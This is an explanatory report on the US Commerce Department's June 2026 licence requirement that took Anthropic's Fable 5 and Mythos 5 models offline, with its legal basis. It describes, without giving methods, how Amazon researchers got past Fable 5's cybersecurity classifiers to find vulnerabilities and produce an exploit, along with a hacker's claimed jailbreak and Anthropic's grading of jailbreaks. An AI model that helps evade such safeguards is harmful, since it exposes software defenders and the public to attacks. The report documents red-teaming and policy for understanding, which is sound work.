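# The US Government's Temporary Block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models in June 2026

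## What was blocked, by whom and for how long

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest AI models. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off that night for everyone, including Americans. The department relaxed the requirement on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. The law firm Mayer Brown called the export controls unprecedented in a client briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

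According to Anthropic, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Here, "the block" means the licence requirement that the Commerce Department imposed, and "the shutdown" means Anthropic's withdrawal of both models from all users to comply with it.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run a copy. Anthropic's users never receive the weights. They send prompts over the internet and receive answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) describes. Because users had no copies, Anthropic could withdraw both models in a single evening.

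The two differ in their safeguards. The most important of these are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a conversation as it happens and stop the main model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival. When a classifier detects one of these subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The company wrote that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

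Mythos 5 runs without some of those safeguards, most importantly the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic at first offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that began in April 2026 and gives selected organisations Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. The names Fable and Mythos refer more to safeguard settings than to separate products. Anthropic was also planning a version for biologists, with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology ones, and called it Fable 5 in one part of its launch announcement and Mythos 5 in another.

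Anthropic split the users this way because of cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that does so. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. The model can also carry an attack through several stages, from scouting a network to moving from one machine to the next. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may type the same question, one to repair a flaw and the other to use it. Anthropic therefore gave the full ability to defenders it had vetted and put classifiers on everyone else's access. In the company's own tests, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks.

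All this depends on the classifiers working. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, either for one specific behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or for a whole class of them (a universal jailbreak). Since the two models share their weights, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards would give any subscriber access to something close to Mythos 5. A narrow jailbreak might unlock nothing that weaker models do not already offer, and Anthropic maintained that the technique in the Amazon report was of this kind.

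### Who gave the order, and whom it covered

Export controls are rules on who can receive or use a technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) develops and interprets US controls on "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have mostly commercial uses but may also have military ones. The order on Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction, without issuing a public rule.

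Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" before Anthropic could send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

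Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, a "foreign person" is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a member of certain protected groups, including refugees and people with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. It therefore applies to a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa, but not to a French colleague with a green card. If a Japanese bank brings staff from Tokyo on visas to work at its Delaware subsidiary, the staff are foreign persons but the subsidiary is not.

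Much of the confusion about the order's reach comes from a change of wording. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) used the phrase "any foreign national", as did many news reports. Taken literally, that phrase includes a French citizen with a green card, whom the definition of a foreign person excludes. The letter also covered every destination, so on a plain reading Anthropic would have needed a licence even for an American citizen using Fable 5 in Paris.

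The order applied to all foreign persons inside the United States as well as to users abroad, according to *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an early Axios report on the letter. Those inside the country included Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the models. The order is often described as a cut-off of users abroad, and the Axios headline can be read that way.

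### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was "available everywhere" from that day, and Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5 immediately. The government therefore did not stop a planned foreign launch, though some coverage gives that impression. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The US government halts the launch of Anthropic’s advanced AI models* does so in its title, but its text places the suspension three days after the launch. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) described the models as "scheduled to launch" in early June.

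People who were using Fable 5 in Toronto or Berlin on June 11 lost a product they already had. Still, there is some basis for mistaking the block for a halted release. An administration official told Axios that the government sent the letter after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. The block also hindered Anthropic's announced plans to widen access to Mythos 5 in the following weeks.

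The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models before their release. KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* noted that this vetting was voluntary for developers. The licence requirement was compulsory and took effect immediately. Late that night, Anthropic announced that it had cut off access to both models. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

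Talks began within days, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Neither model came back that week. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a small technology site, reported that Fable 5 had returned on June 18 with nationality checks, but then withdrew the report and confirmed that both models were still offline on June 22.

Lutnick first eased the block on Friday, June 26, in a second letter, this one to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic. The company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations he listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted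 that the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because Lutnick was choosing which recipients to approve. The annex listed "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 had no such list, because anyone with an account could use it.

On June 30, after Anthropic had added a new classifier and made commitments on future cooperation, Lutnick told Brown in a third letter that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic announced the news on Twitter and promised to begin restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026). On July 1, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, and on its products for programmers and office work. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms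 waited somewhat longer.

The end date for Mythos 5 is less clear. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the wider group of Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, even though the legal requirement no longer applied. The company's July 1 update lists both models as restored but doesn't specify which partners had access.

### Counting the days

The length of the episode depends on what one counts.

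| What one counts | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block: a licence requirement on both models | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |
| The shutdown, for the public (Fable 5) | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| The shutdown, for the first approved US organisations (Mythos 5) | June 12 | June 26 | 14, or slightly more |

Counting both the first and last dates adds one day to each row. American citizens in the United States were never subject to the licence requirement, but they still went without Fable 5 for 19 days.

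News reports vary more widely than this. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) gives 18 days, the correct length of the block. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives "about two and a half weeks", which is slightly less. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, written for the German broadcaster DW on July 1, Sobhan (2026) says Washington acted "about three weeks ago", rounding up from 19 days.

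The lowest figure comes from Fortune (2026), which reported that access had returned "two weeks" after the controls began. That is five days too short. The number may come from Lutnick, who wrote on X that the government had spent the past two weeks working with Anthropic. Anthropic used the same phrase about its review of the Amazon report. Two weeks is also the time between the first letter and the second. Mayer Brown's briefing gives that gap as one week, but the dates it lists, June 12 and June 26, are two weeks apart.

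Nothing published about the order supports the August 2026 date that some coverage gives for the block. The error may come from Cybersecurity News, which displays "Tuesday, August 18, 2026" above its story about the June 30 letter, probably as the current date rather than the article's. No second order against an Anthropic model has come to light between July and early December 2026. Anthropic released successors to both models in that period, versions 5.1 on September 1 and versions 5.2 on November 9. BIS can send "is informed" letters confidentially, so an unpublished one remains possible, but one with the same effect as the June letter would be hard to keep secret because millions of users would notice that the model was gone.

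## The security concern and how serious it was

In his June 12 letter, Lutnick named a kind of risk but gave no facts about Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to explain it. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times said he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, said he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The two descriptions are consistent, since an official who invokes a rule about military intelligence will naturally name that danger. Neither agency reported that he mentioned a jailbreak.

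The jailbreak explanation came from anonymous officials, who gave it to Axios and Politico, and from David Sacks, a presidential science adviser and formerly the White House's AI and crypto "czar". Sacks gave the fullest version in a post on X on June 13. He said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Anthropic was also inferring the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could offer only its "understanding" of what had alarmed officials.

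Nobody in the administration published the case for the block as an argument. Pieced together from these remarks, it has four premises:

1. The bypass gave Fable 5's users a dangerous cyber capability.
2. That capability went beyond what other available models offered.
3. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.
4. No milder measure remained.

The case for the block depends on all four points. A harmless bypass would not have justified it, however badly the phone calls went. If the bypass was dangerous but rival models also allowed it, that would have been a reason to act against the whole industry.

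### What the Amazon researchers obtained

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first members of Project Glasswing. In the days after Fable 5's release, its researchers tested the model's safeguards and found a way around them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic and that the government heard almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a Politico source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities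 of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

Amazon does not appear to have published the report. Public information about it comes mostly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had sent her the report for an opinion. Both say the researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The company had not mentioned this code on June 12, when it described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities.

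Moussouris explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the model on open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Nobody has suggested that Fable 5 found a previously unknown vulnerability. The researchers' report is therefore better evidence about whether the safeguards held than about how much damage a user could do after getting past them.

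The output might have been dangerous because, as Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’*, an attacker could use it to learn where a program is weak. Moussouris replied that defenders need exactly this output every day to find flaws, repair them and check that the repairs work. Her further claim that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail goes too far, because Anthropic had built safeguards to stop Fable 5 from doing some of this work, the researchers got the work anyway, and Anthropic itself called the technique a bypass. But the bypass does not show that the output was very dangerous, because Anthropic had designed Fable 5's safeguards to block even some output that was not.

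### The safety margin

A classifier judges a request without information about who sent it or why, so it will sometimes be wrong, and Anthropic prefers it to err by blocking too much. The company's classifiers allow requests that are plainly harmless. They block plainly harmful requests, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that clearly concern security but may be defensive, such as a search for vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which might include a programmer's question about why a login page crashes on strange input. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users.

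The company grades jailbreaks by how far they reach into these bands:

- A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request through, but the request lies in the safety margin or, at worst, among the ambiguous ones.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak reaches a single harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity.
- A universal jailbreak could help an attacker with one stage of a break-in after another.

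Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, as minor. This grading is slightly generous, because on the company's own scale a search for vulnerabilities is ambiguous rather than probably harmless, and code that exploits a flaw sounds closer to the harmful end. Anthropic defends the grading by pointing to how easily other models produced the same code.

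A wide margin can also make it less likely that a given bypass reached something harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks 100 kinds of request, 10 of them harmful. A tester who gets one kind through at random has a one in ten chance of reaching something harmful. If the developer widens the margin until the classifier blocks 300 kinds, including the same 10 harmful ones, the chance drops to one in thirty. Real testers don't pick at random, and a determined attacker will aim for the harmful requests. Still, a developer who blocks more harmless requests should expect more bypasses that reach nothing harmful.

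The administration considered the same finding serious. Sacks described a hole in the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, and added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The two models share their weights, so Fable 5 has the full capabilities of Mythos behind its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had needed at most two days to get something past those safeguards, and an official could reasonably wonder what a hostile intelligence service would get in two months.

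Both sides could accept that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard and obtained fairly ordinary results. They disagreed about how strongly a small bypass suggests that a large one is likely. Anthropic had reasons to think it was weak evidence. Outside testers, government bodies and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers were also only one layer of defence. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored usage, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could trace and stop attacks. Yet it also expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The most useful evidence would have been a test of whether Amazon's technique also worked on tasks that only a Mythos model can do. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no such ability, but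 it did not describe any such tests.

Some of the dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. Its spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. The company found that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. By Anthropic's standard, Amazon's finding was not a true jailbreak either, although the company called it a narrow one. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) used a simpler standard in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that people had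 bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to have "within days".

### What other models could do

After two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, which was the most alarming item in Amazon's report. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

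Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 matter more than the other models on the list. Opus 4.8 already answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, so a user who got past the classifiers gained little. Kimi K2.7 is an open model whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese and Russian military intelligence users Lutnick had in mind could already use it to do everything in the report, and no US export control could take it away from them.

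Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it wanted the block lifted. It named the models but did not give success rates or say how many attempts each one needed. Some of the result has outside support. Moussouris wrote that Amazon's researchers had tried Opus and Mythos as well as Fable 5, and that every capable model can do this kind of work. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to take over a machine with ransomware.

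Officials compared whole models, whereas Anthropic compared what each model produced on Amazon's test material. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that one official said the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. The officials had a good case on that comparison. The new models led evaluations of cybersecurity skill at their launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Kahn noted that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability. But he also wrote that Amazon's technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's strongest abilities. On the published evidence, therefore, the bypass did not offer anything beyond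 other models, even though the model behind the safeguards was exceptional.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, had tested both the original and the revised safeguards. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This would be a striking concession from the department that imposed the block, but the words are Anthropic's. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official was less positive, saying that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough and pushed for more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed.

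Most independent security specialists who spoke up took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking for an end to the controls, and SC Media counted 126 signatures. The signatories argued that Amazon's technique enabled only secure code review and that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues, who knew a great deal about what other models could do, had signed without reading Amazon's report. She had read it at Anthropic's invitation, and she told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her.

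The claim that Mythos is "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rating of Mythos 5 as better than every other model at these tasks. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the block, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought that the letter's statements contradicted each other. The stronger defence is that, even if Mythos is uniquely good, this bypass did not unlock whatever makes it so. The blogger Zvi made a similar argument in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, saying that an attacker who still has to work out the weakness and assemble the exploit gets no meaningful help beyond what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 provides.

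### The calls before the order

According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei on June 12 to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, saying the jailbreak was not serious, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls, in Sacks's account. Officials told Politico much the same. One senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark Bracy repeats in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

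Anthropic's side gives a different account of that Friday. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier warning. An administration official, by contrast, said that the two sides had talked for hours early that day.

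The deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, but the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, so officials could have pleaded "for hours" even if the first call came at 1 pm. Amodei and his colleagues spent some of that time arguing that the technique was simple, that other models could do the same, and that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Officials were not persuaded and believed that Amazon's findings were "proof" of a national security problem.

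Nobody disputes that Anthropic did not withdraw the models before the order, but accounts differ on whether it refused to fix the flaw. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking summed up the company's opening position as "we're not going to do anything", while a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. A fix was hardly possible in 90 minutes, so the June 12 demand to "fix it or withdraw it" was in practice a demand to withdraw the models. Anthropic later trained a new classifier against the technique, and that work, with the government's tests of it, took a good part of the following weeks.

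If Amazon reported the finding as promptly as Herrera and Nolan say, Anthropic knew about it before the government called and could have prepared a response, and perhaps a provisional block, before Friday afternoon. That lends some weight to the complaint of one source familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the whole affair. Zvi was less sympathetic in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. He read the "lack of seriousness" as Anthropic asking for details instead of rushing to take down a product over something GPT-5.5 could also do.

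The two sides also disagree about the days before the release. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's deployment, while a source close to the company said only that officials had received several notices and had not objected. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with an administration official's claim that the government had tried to get the release paused. The agencies may have disagreed with each other. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

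An official also told The Information that the order was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, according to a headline summary in its article *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. If so, the severity of the bypass mattered less than Sacks suggested, and a company that had taken its model down for the weekend might have faced no order over the same flaw. A regulator may reasonably care whether a developer cooperates, but that is a different justification from the danger of the jailbreak. It also left room for the suspicion that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic over an earlier dispute, which Sacks denied.

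### Whether a milder measure remained

There is a serious argument for acting fast. On June 12 officials had a report from a trusted company and were not certain how far the technique reached, while hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The government could later restore access, but it could not undo an attack on a bank or a hospital. If officials believed that a user might reach Mythos's full ability, a temporary shutdown was a defensible precaution.

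The security argument supports a pause, but officials could have set a deadline longer than 90 minutes, shared their evidence in writing, or limited the order to Fable 5. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the time the letter arrived. Even people who spoke to Axios about the administration's side of the story described the order as hasty and too broad. Two weeks later, Lutnick approved a list of trusted US organisations for Mythos 5, which showed that narrower terms were workable, although by then his staff knew much more.

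The jailbreak is least able to explain why the block included Mythos 5. Its vetted users were meant to have the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a hole in those safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Another concern, reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), explains its inclusion better. A source said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan described this as a suspicion that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article mentions only access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that the White House never raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak.

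The suspicion went back some weeks, to when officials concluded that a foreign telecommunications company with access to Mythos had ties to China. The White House says officials threatened export controls at that point, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut the firm off without any threat. The Washington Post identified the firm as South Korean, other reports named SK Telecom, and SK said there was no basis for linking it to China. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) also mentioned a fear in Washington that adversaries might steal an American model's weights. A jailbreak does not give anyone the weights, so fixing Fable 5 would not have reduced that risk.

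One official gave Axios another reason on the first night, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This conflicts with Sacks's account, in which Fable 5 could return as soon as Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. It also makes the 90-minute ultimatum look odd, because changes to Anthropic's classifiers would not have made the government's systems safer. Lutnick may simply have wanted the models offline. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick after receiving the letter and pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

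### What remains unpublished

The most important gap is the government's own assessment. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official had told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. If those tests came before the order, the testers had roughly a day between Jassy's call and the ultimatum. Neither official said what the tests covered or what they found.

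If a published result showed that CAISI had used Amazon's technique to get Fable 5 to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, Anthropic's comparison with Haiku 4.5 would be irrelevant. Zvi thought Anthropic was very unlikely to be wrong, because such a mistake would be too damaging to the company, but he would not rule it out until someone could verify the technical claims.

The evidence for Chinese access is also missing. Albergotti could not establish which organisation had accessed Mythos, how it did so, or how the White House found out. At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, but their names and complaints are still unknown.

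## The legal instrument: a private letter from the Commerce Department

The government could keep its assessment to itself partly because it acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately without publishing its reasons. Lutnick used this letter far more broadly than the department had used earlier ones, and the two legal provisions he cited were poorly suited to such broad use.

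### How an "is informed" letter works

An exporter normally decides for itself whether it needs a licence, based on what it is selling, where the item is going and what it knows about the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, section 744.22 of the EAR and one of the provisions Lutnick cited, requires a licence if a company knows that an item is meant for an agency such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Under paragraph (b), even if the company has no such knowledge, BIS may inform it "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for specific exports because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such an agency. The company then needs the licence whatever it believes about its customers.

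BIS has similar powers that apply in other circumstances. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the June 12 letter became public, mentioned only the power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.22 gives the power to BIS, and the other provision Lutnick cited gives it to the Commerce Secretary. Lutnick could presumably sign under both because BIS is part of his department.

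The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this lets BIS avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public comments before issuing the final one. According to S&P Global, Kessler said in July that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had gone through no interagency review.

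The letter gave no grace period. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, mention that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's side, that deadline came from the phone call before the letter.

A company that wants to keep exporting can apply for a licence. Anthropic would have had to apply through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and mention the letter in the form's "Additional Information" field, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a trade-press account of the letter's terms. Section 744.22 also requires applicants to supply everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user in question. A firm with one shipment and one doubtful buyer can do this, but it is hard to see what Anthropic could have written about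 hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of whom had no military connection.

BIS charges no fee for license applications, and federal law encourages but does not require it to decide them within 30 days. The block lasted 18 days, so BIS could have met that target on an application filed the first evening and still decided it after the block had ended.

Ignoring the letter would have been an offence, because the U.S. Code forbids anyone to violate an order made under ECRA, or to cause or aid a violation. A cloud company that kept selling Fable 5 to customers in Germany might therefore have been liable alongside Anthropic if those sales counted as exports. A wilful violation is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines and take away a company's right to export.

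The letter had no expiry date. HEAL Security reported that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, and Lutnick ended the block with such a letter, without granting a licence. In his last letter, he reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that he gave no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

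### Other ways to restrict an export

BIS has several other tools, which news reports on the block often conflated. Suppose BIS fears that a Chinese military laboratory will get an American company's microscope. It could publish a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, requiring every American seller to get a licence for certain kinds of sale. It could add that type of microscope to the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and its own licence requirements, which apply whoever makes the product. It could put the laboratory on the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties, so that any American company would need a licence to supply it. If the maker had already applied for a licence, BIS could refuse that one sale.

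BIS could also write to the maker alone. The maker's competitors would receive no letter and could keep offering similar microscopes to the same laboratory. OpenAI and Google were in roughly the competitors' position on June 12.

Some of these tools were of little use against Anthropic that evening. The company had no pending licence application for BIS to refuse, and the government had no particular foreign buyer to list. The control list had no working entry for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added one for model weights, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration's policy is not to enforce it.

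BIS could have published a rule quickly. ECRA exempts most of its work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules, and BIS often issues a rule first and takes comments afterwards. It created the military-intelligence controls through an "interim final rule", *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). A rule in June would mainly have differed from the letter by being public and applying to every developer with a comparable model.

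Lutnick required a licence for exports and did not forbid them outright, so HSF Kramer's description of the letter as a "cease-and-desist directive" is slightly wrong. The difference was small in practice, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to.

### The letters about chips

Before June, BIS used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security explains that they usually concerned particular buyers and often came before wider, public restrictions. The best-known recipient is Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. A letter of August 2022 required it to get a licence before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, and that October BIS published a rule on advanced chips that applied to every seller. HSF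 Kramer mentions another letter to Nvidia in 2025 covering the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within the earlier limits.

These letters are good precedents for the procedure Lutnick followed, since in each case the government privately told one company that it needed a licence, with immediate effect and no public comment. They are much weaker precedents for the scope of his order. Nvidia needed a licence to send a physical product to a few countries and could still sell the same chip in Canada, whereas Anthropic needed one for every country and for foreign persons in its own offices.

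AI models also differ from chips in how much control the seller keeps. A seller can't get a chip back once it has left for Shanghai, so a government that wants to control it has to act before the sale. Anthropic keeps its models on servers it controls or rents and can close an account at any time, so a blanket requirement in advance is less necessary. But it can't take back an answer a user has already copied, and a single working exploit might be enough to do harm.

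### What the June 12 letter covered

Outsiders spent several days guessing at the letter's legal basis. Reuters saw the letter on June 15, and Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review. Some early legal commentary, including Just Security's and Rozenshtein's, therefore discusses the authority Lutnick probably used rather than the letter he signed.

He required a licence for several kinds of transaction, which HEAL Security matched to definitions in the EAR. If Anthropic sent a model from California to a data centre in Ireland, that would be an export. Moving it from Ireland to Japan would be a reexport, and passing it from one Irish company to another would be an in-country transfer. Releasing it to an Indian engineer in San Francisco would be a deemed export, which legally counts as an export to India.

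All of these fit a copy of a model better than a conversation with one. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) Whether answering a foreign user's prompt exports anything is also disputed. Anthropic acted as though the letter covered all access, without testing whether it did.

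Lutnick also named the two models as a whole, without singling out their weights or the cyber abilities that worried officials. The same requirement applied to a student in Oslo who wanted help with a history essay and to someone trying to break into a power company. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies, as his authority.

### Military intelligence and a worldwide order

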